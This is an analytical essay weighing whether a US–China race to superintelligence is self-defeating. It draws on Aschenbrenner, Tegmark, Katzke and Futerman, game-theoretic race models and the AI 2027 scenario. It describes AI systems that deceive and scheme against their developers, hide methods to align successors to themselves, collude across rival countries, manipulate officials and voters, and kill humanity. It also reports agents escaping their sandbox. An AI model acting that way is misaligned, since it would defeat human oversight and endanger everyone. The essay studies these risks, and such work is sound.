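# The argument that a US–China race to superintelligence is self-defeating

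## The case for racing and three arguments against it

Since 2024, some US officials, AI executives and writers have argued that the United States must build superhuman AI before China does. Opponents reply that such a race would be self-defeating because a country that raced to make itself safer would end up in more danger, even if it won. This reply has several versions, which rest on different assumptions.

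Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all of them. Some researchers expect the step from AGI to ASI to be short, because AI that can do AI research could help build its own successors, a feedback loop they call an intelligence explosion. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend, and a misaligned system pursues other goals. Loss of control means that people can no longer constrain what a system does. Even if AI stays under control, a few people, firms or officials could use it to gain power that courts, legislatures and voters cannot check. This separate worry is called power concentration.

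### The case for racing

The fullest case for racing comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers developing a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade. He illustrates the advantage of a technological lead with the 1991 Gulf War. The US-led coalition barely matched Iraq in troops and tanks, but its equipment was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours and left 292 dead on the coalition side and 20,000 to 50,000 on the Iraqi side. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage. It might even neutralize an enemy's nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories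 could produce thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. In a fast intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months might be enough.

He also thinks China can compete. It can make adequate chips, it has added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and its spies can steal algorithms from poorly guarded American labs.

Aschenbrenner takes misalignment seriously and sees it as a reason to get ahead. With a two-year lead, the United States could use some of that time for safety, for example by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion or by devoting much of its computing power to alignment research. With a two-month lead it could do neither, and he expects that a narrow win would be pyrrhic. He thinks a treaty is fanciful while either side could still win. Once an American victory is certain, he would have the United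 States offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules on safety and nonproliferation.

The strongest case for racing is a case for a long lead, and Aschenbrenner agrees with his critics that a close race would be a disaster. They disagree about whether the United States can get a long lead. His own claims are in tension here, since the better China's prospects are, the more reason the United States has to hurry and the less of a lead it will have to use for safety work. His answer is to stop leaks from American labs, which he expects would keep them comfortably ahead. The safety of his plan therefore depends on counter-espionage, and on Washington choosing to use the lead for safety work. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that Washington would make that choice, because the Trump administration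 has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for alignment.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the top recommendation of 32, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication. The Commission meant systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is already close to ASI. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover", and that contracts with AI companies were the way to do it.

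### Three replies

Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford answered with an internal critique in their policy paper *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). They grant what the racers believe about ASI and argue that these beliefs undermine the case for racing, because if they are true, a race risks war between great powers, loss of control of the ASI, and the end of liberal democracy in the country that wins.

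Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT and is president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024. The essay is a polemic against a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly, gain "robust military superiority" and offer other countries a share of the benefits. Tegmark calls this a suicide race. He argues that developers will build AGI before they know how to control it, so both sides will suffer a huge loss as soon as either one finishes, unlike in an ordinary arms race, where the winner at least comes out ahead of the other side. He repeated the charge in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), a statement his institute released the day after the Commission's report.

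The third work, *AI 2027* by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors (2025), is a forecast written as a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Alexander is a blogger. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In October 2027, with DeepCent two months behind, a committee of managers and officials must decide what to do about Agent-4, an AI that OpenBrain's own researchers suspect of working against them. In one ending the committee presses on and AI wipes out humanity, while in the other the committee slows down and people stay in control.

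On the *AI 2027* website, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario "not a recommendation or exhortation". They think slowing down is a better choice than racing, but they do not endorse many of the other decisions in both branches. They say 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI at the time of writing, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Their recommendations followed in July 2026, when Thomas Larsen, one of the five who wrote the scenario, and others proposed an international deal and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

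### What "self-defeating" means

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing are also reasons against it. They take no position on how likely loss of control is. They claim only that anyone who expects ASI to overpower the world's militaries must also expect an uncontrolled ASI to threaten the state that built it. The argument does not apply to readers who do not expect ASI to be that powerful.

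Tegmark argues that the winner of the race would gain nothing, because AGI will probably arrive before anyone can control it. His argument needs no assumptions about military dominance or how states reason, but it does depend on this factual claim, so a convincing method of control would refute it. He more or less admits this when he challenges readers to cite or publish an actual plan.

In *AI 2027* the race is self-defeating in a looser, causal sense, because fear of a rival pushes decision-makers into a choice that ruins them. Kokotajlo and colleagues cannot mean that every race must end badly, since the same starting point also leads to the slowdown ending. They wrote the racing ending first because it seemed to them the most plausible continuation, and that judgement deserves some weight. But one imagined scenario, however careful, is weak evidence about how often real committees would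 make the same choice.

### The two premises and their reach

Katzke and Futerman identify two assumptions behind the argument for racing. One is that ASI gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, a lead great enough to defeat any rival. They argue that this requires a sudden jump in capability. If capability rose gradually, other states could start ASI projects and keep rough parity. And if it were clear early on who was going to win, the losers would have time to interfere. ASI would also have to undo nuclear deterrence, since a rival that can still threaten to destroy American cities has not been defeated.

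The case for racing assumes that ASI would give the winner a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against ASI, and other writers who think espionage would make any lead short-lived. If ASI brings no decisive advantage, a country can survive coming second and doesn't need a crash programme. Being unsure whether it would bring one also gives little support to racing, because the more likely a decisive advantage seems, the more a country has to gain by winning and the more it has to fear from a cornered rival or an uncontrolled system.

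The other assumption is that states understand what ASI could do and put their own survival first. Political scientists call the second part of this assumption defensive realism. According to Katzke and Futerman, the case for racing depends on both parts, because the United States would have no one to race if China saw no promise in ASI, and because supporters of racing say they want protection rather than conquest.

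The critique fits its targets less well here. Aschenbrenner expects the Chinese Communist Party to "wake up" as AI revenues and capabilities climb, and he wants to secure the lead before then. Katzke and Futerman reply that an unaware rival gives no reason to race, which misses this argument from timing. Still, a head start only postpones the problem, because on Aschenbrenner's own account China wakes up before ASI arrives, and by then it can see that it is losing. Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the years after the Soviet collapse, is also hard to describe as merely a wish to survive. A government that wanted supremacy for its own sake would fall outside the critique's premise, though it could still lose control of an ASI, as any government could.

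Katzke and Futerman acknowledge the main limit of their critique. They judged that in late 2024 the dominant view in US politics was that the country should keep a general technological advantage over China, which is a different aim from getting to ASI first. Someone can want better chips, more data centres and faster adoption of AI, and expect the benefits to spread slowly through the economy as those of the Industrial Revolution did. The internal critique does not apply to them, because they do not assume a decisive military advantage. Tegmark's argument might still apply, because it covers any push for AGI, whatever the motive.

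In practice, it is hard to distinguish seeking a general lead from racing to superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman have trouble with this too. In a shorter version of their paper, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they wrote that the United States seemed to be moving towards a race. Their evidence was new export controls on chips and models, an order from President Biden to speed up AI infrastructure, and Stargate, a private data-centre venture whose investors promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. Someone who wanted only a general lead could have welcomed all of these. The same chips and data centres serve either aim, so a government could move from one to the other without deciding to.

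### Are the two countries racing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in a 2026 book chapter that the story of a China locked in a race to ASI is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him and mostly agree. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They also point out that much of the lobbying comes from the tech industry, and they compare it to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat.

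They also doubt that Washington is racing consistently. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls, and it lets Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to China under certain conditions. A government set on reaching ASI first would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips to build it. But President Trump talks as if the United States is in a race. In September 2026 he proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that the United States was leading China and would continue to. Perhaps the administration wants both to sell chips and to win. If so, the exports are evidence that it is running the race badly, and they reduce the long lead that Aschenbrenner's plan requires.

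The clearest sign of a race on the Chinese side comes from a company. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, presented a roadmap with AGI as a starting point and ASI as the goal. A corporate roadmap is not a state programme, and Wu had reason to impress customers because Alibaba sells cloud computing. But companies make up most of the American side too. Kokotajlo and colleagues open by quoting Sam Altman, who says OpenAI has set its sights on "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Anyone who counts that as evidence of a race should count Wu's roadmap too. Outsiders have not seen a matching push from the Chinese state.

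*AI 2027* places that push in mid-2026, when China's leader commits himself to AGI, begins to nationalise AI research and starts gathering the country's chips at a guarded site beside a nuclear power plant. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear to be trying to beat the United States to ASI, "at any rate in public". That qualification matters because a secret programme might be hard to detect from outside, at least until it needed data centres on the scale described in the scenario.

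If they are right, China is not yet racing, and advocates of racing must rely on a prediction that it will. Acting on that prediction could make it true. Tegmark holds that an American dash for AGI "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one. Rendall and colleagues warn more cautiously that China may feel compelled to race if the American narrative becomes widely accepted.

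## How racing is said to cause loss of control

Critics of the race argue that competition adds to the danger of losing control of AI, though a company with no rivals could lose control too. Tegmark argues that racing leaves researchers too little time to learn how to control AGI. Katzke and Futerman argue that the kind of ASI worth racing for would also be the hardest to control. In *AI 2027*, people see a warning sign but carry on because a rival is close behind.

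### The suicide race

Tegmark was talking about a "suicide race" by the spring of 2023. *Summary the case for halting AI development* quotes him using the phrase in a podcast interview recorded a few hours before the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, then used it to answer the loudest objection he heard, "But China!" He wrote that the race to superintelligence was "probably a suicide race whose only winner is 'it'", meaning the AI. In his institute's November 2024 statement, he left out the "probably" and wrote, "An AGI race is a suicide race."

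Max Tegmark gives the fullest version of the argument in *The Hopium Wars*. He expects AGI to arrive before a method of controlling it. Engineers built aeroplanes long before anyone could build a mechanical bird, and he argues that AI companies have likewise found a way to build thinking machines without understanding how brains work. He says most of what they call alignment trains a language model not to say bad things, rather than not to want them. He also expected the first AGI to be a hybrid of language models, memory and other software, and in 2024 there was hardly any research on controlling hybrids. He does not believe that a company might have a secret plan for controlling AGI, because a company that lost the race would still want the winner's AGI to be under control, and so has a strong reason to publish its plan.

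Even if all this is right, the argument depends little on the race itself. A single company working at its own pace would also end in disaster unless it stopped and waited for the science of control to catch up. Competition makes stopping harder, and Tegmark expects it to make both sides cut corners as well.

Two years later, Tegmark's premise about control still looks sound. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The word "suicide" is harder to justify. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and Tegmark's 2023 essay relied on a survey in which half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction. These odds are terrible but far from the "almost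 inevitable result" in Tegmark's 2024 statement, and a government that believed the risk was 10% might decide to take it.

Tegmark wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them accomplish specific goals, such as developing medicines or driving cars. Under his proposal, governments would set safety standards for AI as they do for drugs and aircraft. Companies could sell any tool that met the standards, but they could not sell AGI until someone could give a quantitative guarantee of its safety. One of his examples of such a guarantee is a jet engine failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. For something as dangerous as AGI, the standards would cover development as well as sale. He thinks the United States and China would each adopt such rules out of self-interest, and would then have a reason to press other countries to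 adopt them.

Under this proposal, a system counts as a tool if people can control it, regardless of how capable it is. Control is a sensible criterion, but it is hard to apply. A general-purpose agent that writes software and browses the web may behave like a tool on most days, but it is difficult to see how anyone would determine its failure rate to four decimal places.

The Future of Life Institute made a similar proposal to the public in October 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and more than 71,000 people have now signed. The target is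 narrower than in Tegmark's 2024 essay, since companies could obey the prohibition and still build AGI. The statement does not mention China or how countries would verify each other's compliance.

The institute also released a poll, which Hardin (2026) summarised in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. In it, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark's comment that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" goes further than the poll, because someone can be undecided, or want more regulation, without opposing a race.

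### Why a decisive ASI would be hard to control

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who expects ASI to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect loss of control to be more harmful and more likely.

The harm would be greater because such an ASI could also defeat its own country's army. Unlike nuclear weapons, which people have to launch, an ASI would get much of its military value from acting on its own. Its developers would have to specify the right goals, and even then it might learn different ones in training. Since power is useful for almost any goal, even a harmless-looking mistake in its goals could produce a system that seeks power.

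The argument holds that a race would make loss of control more likely. To have a decisive advantage, a superintelligence would need to beat every other advanced AI and every army in the world, including any alliance between them. The argument therefore assumes a sudden jump in capability. Methods that control one system may fail on a system many times more capable, and during a sudden jump researchers would have little time to invent new ones.

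Both points are good reasons to fear a decisive ASI, but neither is specific to racing. If the technology itself produces the jump, a cautious country with no rivals would face it too. Only the last step of the argument connects racing to loss of control. It holds that competition gives states a reason to move resources from control research to capabilities research. The paper supports this step with a couple of sentences and a citation to a model that is older than the current race.

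*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures the enmity between them. A disaster gives every team zero, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes in restating the model.

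Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth at most *s* − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower gains by undercutting the leader whenever *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level no higher than Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is larger than *e*.

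With a lead of 0.3, the leader can be completely safe if *e* is 0.3 or less. If *e* is 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and runs a 40% risk of disaster. If *e* is 1, so that a rival's victory is as bad as a catastrophe, the risk is 70%. The units are arbitrary. Aschenbrenner is right that a longer lead allows more safety, but the more the leader dreads losing, the less safety a given lead allows, and the case for racing China rests on that dread. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", which would correspond to an *e* close to 1 in the model.

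Armstrong and colleagues found that adding more teams can also increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They were surprised to find that information about where teams stand can increase it too. Two teams that know they are level take no safety precautions, whereas a team that is unsure where it stands may take some. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result, because rivals who learn that they are far apart may compete less. It also finds that races tend to be more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely, which supports Katzke and Futerman's argument. In the two-team example, the follower takes more risk than the leader, and *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern.

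*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers an explanation of why the fear of catastrophe does not stop the racers. A simplified example illustrates it. Suppose that somebody will build AGI whatever one racer does, that the winner gets a prize *V* if all goes well, and that there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe in which everyone loses *D*. Building it first is worth (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* on average, and letting a rival build it is worth −*pD*. The difference is (1 − *p*)*V*, which does not depend on *D*, so making the catastrophe worse does not change the decision.

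This works only if the rival will go ahead regardless. If holding back would prevent or delay AGI, the catastrophe is again a reason not to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time. In this model, the firms race for ever when the risk is low but do not race when it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to hold back. The models therefore disagree on whether rational rivals will race to disaster, and much depends on what each rival believes the other will do.

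All of these models are simple. In the one by Armstrong and colleagues, each team makes a single choice, safety never makes a product better, and everyone knows exactly how much risk they are taking. Real decision-makers would have to guess the risk, and *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which they misjudge it.

### The vote in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain depends on Agent-4 for its research by September 2027. The company's safety team writes a memo explaining why it suspects Agent-4. The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and use an older model, Agent-3, to help design a successor that people can understand. But the evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is two months behind.

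In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee. The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, and that the whole project relies on an AI that may be misaligned. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give up America's lead, unless the government can sabotage the Chinese project or negotiate a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets extra safety training while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

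The quick fixes make the warning signs disappear without solving the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. In November DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States will use AI to overthrow his government, and his safety experts have persuaded him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees.

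Over the next few months Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. In 2028 DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned, recognises what Agent-5 is doing, and the two agree to support each other's interests against humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both countries rush to arm and create special zones where AI runs the factories. In 2029 they make peace and agree to replace both AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want America and China to flourish but actually serves the two AIs that designed it. By mid-2030 its factories have run out of room, and it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

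The rivalry with China explains the vote, because the committee would have had much less reason to hurry without DeepCent. It also explains why two wary militaries let AI design and run their weapons. But these choices are fatal only because Agent-4 is misaligned. If Agent-4 had been loyal, the same vote might have given the United States the kind of victory that Aschenbrenner hopes for, whatever the winners then did with it. The deal between the two AIs also requires the Chinese system to be misaligned.

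Agent-4 is already misaligned before the committee votes, because of how OpenBrain trained it. In the scenario's other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The next model still has bad goals, but researchers can read its reasoning and catch it plotting. So the story is mainly about how competition stops people from fixing a problem they already have. Readers who think misalignment is unlikely or easy to fix have little reason to accept the rest of the argument.

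Refusing the Chinese offer is a different kind of mistake from the October vote. The committee votes out of fear of losing. By November the Americans are further ahead and China wants to stop, but the Americans carry on because they expect to win.

### Would a leader use its lead?

Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the leader in the race behaving better than this and spending its lead on safety. In 2026 two American companies did pause alone, at least briefly, although Tegmark had written in 2023 that "No player can pause alone."

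Axios reported that in August OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic also announced a delay, though no incident prompted it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Dario Amodei, 2026) says the company will put off pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

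These pauses are evidence that companies in a close race will give up a little time for safety. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, modelled Anthropic's delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. This may be partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. A delay this small is easy for a leader to accept, but it does not give the world much more time to prepare. No company has tried the kind of pause Aschenbrenner had in mind, which was something like six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

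It is also unclear whether governments would be as willing as companies to slow down. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." If Washington took over the leading projects, as some advocates of racing want, people who think like Bessent might decide how to use the lead.

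AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (January 2026) describes a scenario in which the race among American companies is closer than in *AI 2027*, with two strong competitors only a month behind OpenBrain. The model by Armstrong and colleagues would suggest that a closer race leads to a worse outcome, but in this scenario people survive. One competitor rushes out an AI that causes four deaths in a hospital, and the public outcry leads the company to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 4% to 9%. After the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the President eventually orders a shutdown, even though this risks losing the race, and China does take the lead for a while. The government then merges the American projects, and 20% of their computing power goes to alignment and control.

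According to the commentary on the scenario, close competition gives companies a reason to neglect safety, but it also brings powerful AI to market sooner, where the public can see what it does, and gives more companies a chance to get alignment right. The new scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the US government somewhat more competent than in *AI 2027*, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of competition. Kokotajlo thought the turn of events "a bit too optimistic" and wondered whether the United States would have kept racing.

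According to the commentary, the scenario puts little weight on the extra pressure from close rivals because OpenBrain, in *AI 2027*, devotes only 3% of its computing power to alignment anyway. This complicates the claim that racing causes loss of control. If a company with a comfortable lead over its American competitors would spend so little, removing the pressure might not make it spend much more.

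The dates in *AI 2027* have become less certain too. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project no longer called 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI, saying only that it "remains a top possibility". It added that events would unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035, because the scenario depends more on how quickly AI improves once it can do AI research than on when that begins. This is reasonable, but it means that a missed date would be only weak evidence against the scenario. The speed of the later steps is a better test. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", and in *AI 2027* a superhuman AI researcher, Agent-4, arrives one year after that.

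## How racing is said to concentrate power

The argument that racing concentrates power concerns the case where the United States wins the race and its ASI does exactly what its operators tell it to do. It comes mainly from Katzke and Futerman, and from the less bleak of the two endings of *AI 2027*. Tegmark's suicide-race argument does not cover this case, because he expects that nobody will control the first AGI, and an uncontrolled AGI cannot make anyone a dictator. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement is slightly relevant, since a secret crash programme could hardly win the "strong public buy-in" that the statement calls for. Rendall and colleagues name being overtaken, war and loss of control as the three dangers of a race, and leave out domestic power.

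### From foreign armies to the home front

The usual argument for beating China to ASI is that a Chinese victory would be a victory for authoritarianism. Katzke and Futerman would also rather see the United States dominate the world than China or Russia, provided that it stayed a liberal democracy, but they doubt that it would.

Racers assume that ASI could defeat any army in the world, including America's. Only a few people would give the system its orders, perhaps the leaders of one company, the head of a government project or part of the national security establishment. They would have the same decisive advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, and a coup would be far more likely to succeed. Even if courts and Congress kept all their formal powers, liberal democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of those few people.

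Anyone who wants to seize a country has needed soldiers and officials willing to help, and nuclear weapons did not change that. In their notes on power grabs, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain how AI could remove that need. Once an army of drones and robots is stronger than the human army, it no longer matters what human soldiers are willing to fight for. An ASI under perfect control would obey every order, which would make it an ideal tool for a coup. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an ASI would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, similar to a soldier's duty to refuse illegal orders.

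All of this applies to any controlled ASI with a decisive advantage, including one that a cautious country with no rivals took 30 years to build. Katzke and Futerman doubt that such a system could be compatible with democracy. If no institution could limit its power, they write, the best anyone could hope for would be "enlightened despotism". This is a reason never to build such an ASI, but it is a reason to go slowly only if the extra time might produce a remedy.

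Their narrower claim about racing is that even if someone could design an ASI that answered to democratic institutions, a country in a race would have to build it quickly, in secret and without public input, and would have no time to work out the design. This is plausible but too strong as a general rule, since the United States ran its race to the Moon largely in public. The claim better fits the race Aschenbrenner proposes, because his plan depends on keeping secrets from Chinese spies.

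Elsewhere in the paper, Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could hardly hide an ASI project from China, which would notice the data centres and their electricity use. The two claims are compatible, because foreign intelligence services may know that a project exists while American voters do not know whose orders the system obeys, which is what matters for the danger of a coup.

### The slowdown ending

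In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people keep control of AI and a small committee holds most of the power. The ending begins when the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory of Agent-4's half a million copies, so they have to write to each other in English. It also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies. They learn that Agent-4 has worked out how to read the inner workings of AI systems and has hidden the method so that it could align its successor to itself. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, which reasons in plain English and makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

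This caution reduces OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. To protect the remaining lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the five American companies closest behind OpenBrain and has them sell most of their computing power to it, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The companies' leaders go along with this partly because they get a place in the merged project. The committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

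Some of these people fantasise about taking over the world. A few executives and security staff could secretly train the AIs to be loyal to them. A chief executive whose orders the AI already followed could tell it to make its successors loyal to him, which Kokotajlo and colleagues think would probably be legal. Nobody attempts a takeover, because some members have scruples and others fear that their allies or the AIs would betray them. It also helps that Safer-1 reasons in English, which lets researchers spot hidden loyalties as well as misaligned thoughts. The committee then requires all its members to approve any change to the AI's governing document, and lets each member read the others' conversations with the AI.

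By December DeepCent has caught up, but OpenBrain has five times as much computing power and will soon regain the lead. China wants both sides to slow down and considers going to war if it cannot get its way. Neither government trusts the other to keep an agreement, so they do nothing. In January 2028 OpenBrain produces Safer-2, which is aligned as well as readable. Its successor, Safer-3, gives the President three options: do nothing, race hard or make a deal. He chooses to race. By April, after a slowdown of a few months, the company has a superintelligence, Safer-4. Some of its researchers beg for more time to check whether Safer-4 is aligned, but the company presses on because DeepCent is close behind.

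The AIs arrange the settlement with China in July. DeepCent-2, the Chinese system, is misaligned and secretly offers to betray its own country. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space for its side, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest, including a few per cent extra for agreeing to the overthrow of the Chinese government. The two AIs also write a decoy peace treaty for the public. Both countries begin replacing their chips with new ones that run only Consensus-1, an AI that will enforce the secret deal regardless of any later orders. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while China's leaders hear only about the decoy. In 2030, pro-democracy protests in China turn into a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years, followed by elections. Countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control.

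The 2028 US election is mostly fair. The committee gives both parties equal help from its AI, partly out of idealism and partly because someone might blow the whistle otherwise. When voters ask who controls the AIs, the opposition candidate says Congress should. The Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow, and he wins easily. Voters do not know that the version of Safer-4 they use has instructions to improve their opinion of AI.

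In the slowdown ending, most people become rich by today's standards, but the Oversight Committee still decides what the AIs do. In a note to the race ending, Kokotajlo and colleagues take the word "Conditioners" from C. S. Lewis, who used it for people with the power to shape all later generations as they please. They write that the Conditioners are the misaligned AIs in the race ending and the Oversight Committee in the slowdown ending.

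Kokotajlo and colleagues do not expect this arrangement to last. Sooner or later the public would realise how much power the committee had and demand it back, and the committee would have to give it up or end democracy. They find both outcomes plausible. Members who wanted to share power could alert Congress, which could act as long as the committee was divided and the AIs did not all serve one side. But other members might be ambitious, or afraid that a more open government would uncover their past crimes, and they would have an AI adviser that could plan a takeover with very little risk of failure. The struggle would probably be over by the end of 2028, before outsiders noticed it.

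Like the race ending, the slowdown ending is limited as evidence because it is a story. But it fills a gap in Katzke and Futerman's argument, which moves quickly from ASI to a coup. In the slowdown ending, a handful of people gain control of the world's most powerful technology through a series of mostly legal steps, each with a respectable reason. Many of these reasons come from the rivalry with China, including the reasons for merging the companies, building a robot army and keeping Congress out.

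### Would freedom do better without a race?

Supporters of racing can reply that a Chinese victory would be worse than an American one, because an American committee might hand power back to voters, while the Chinese Communist Party has no competitive elections to return to. Katzke and Futerman accept that ranking, but it includes only the ways a race could end and omits the option of not racing.

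Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has a 70% chance of winning the race, and that liberal democracy survives half of all American victories and no Chinese ones. Racing then gives democracy a 35% chance of surviving (0.7 × 0.5). That is far better than if the United States holds back while China races on and wins, but much worse than if both countries hold back and democracy continues roughly as before. The reply therefore works only if China would race whatever the United States did.

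Aschenbrenner relies on "the wisdom of the Framers" to protect freedom after an American victory. But the framers of the US constitution protected freedom by dividing power among institutions, which is hard to do when a single system can overpower all of them.

Power might remain divided if several companies had AI of similar strength. Katzke and Futerman pay little attention to this possibility. A lead over China is not the same as a lead over other American companies, so it would not be enough for them to reply that an ASI with a decisive advantage would by definition have no close competitor. If China were two years behind and three American companies were within a month of each other, the United States could dominate abroad while no single company dominated at home. A government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would threaten that balance if it gathered the best researchers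 and chips in one place.

Courts and elections might also keep limiting power, especially if developers prepare for the danger. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest training AIs to follow the law, testing whether military AIs would help with a coup, and having those AIs stay out of any real constitutional crisis. These measures would work only if the people in charge adopted them before they had a reason not to. Elections are also vulnerable long before anyone has a robot army. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (July 2026), Kokotajlo warns that a subtle bias in chatbots could swing elections undetected. He ranks concentration of power second among the five big problems that superintelligence would create, behind loss of control.

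Critics of racing are most troubled by the objection that slowing down can also concentrate power. In *AI 2027*, the President merges the companies because OpenBrain is using up its lead to work on safety. The scenario's treaty concentrates power further by giving enforcement to an AI that no later government can overrule. In the real world, any body strong enough to stop every secret superintelligence project would be hard to keep in check.

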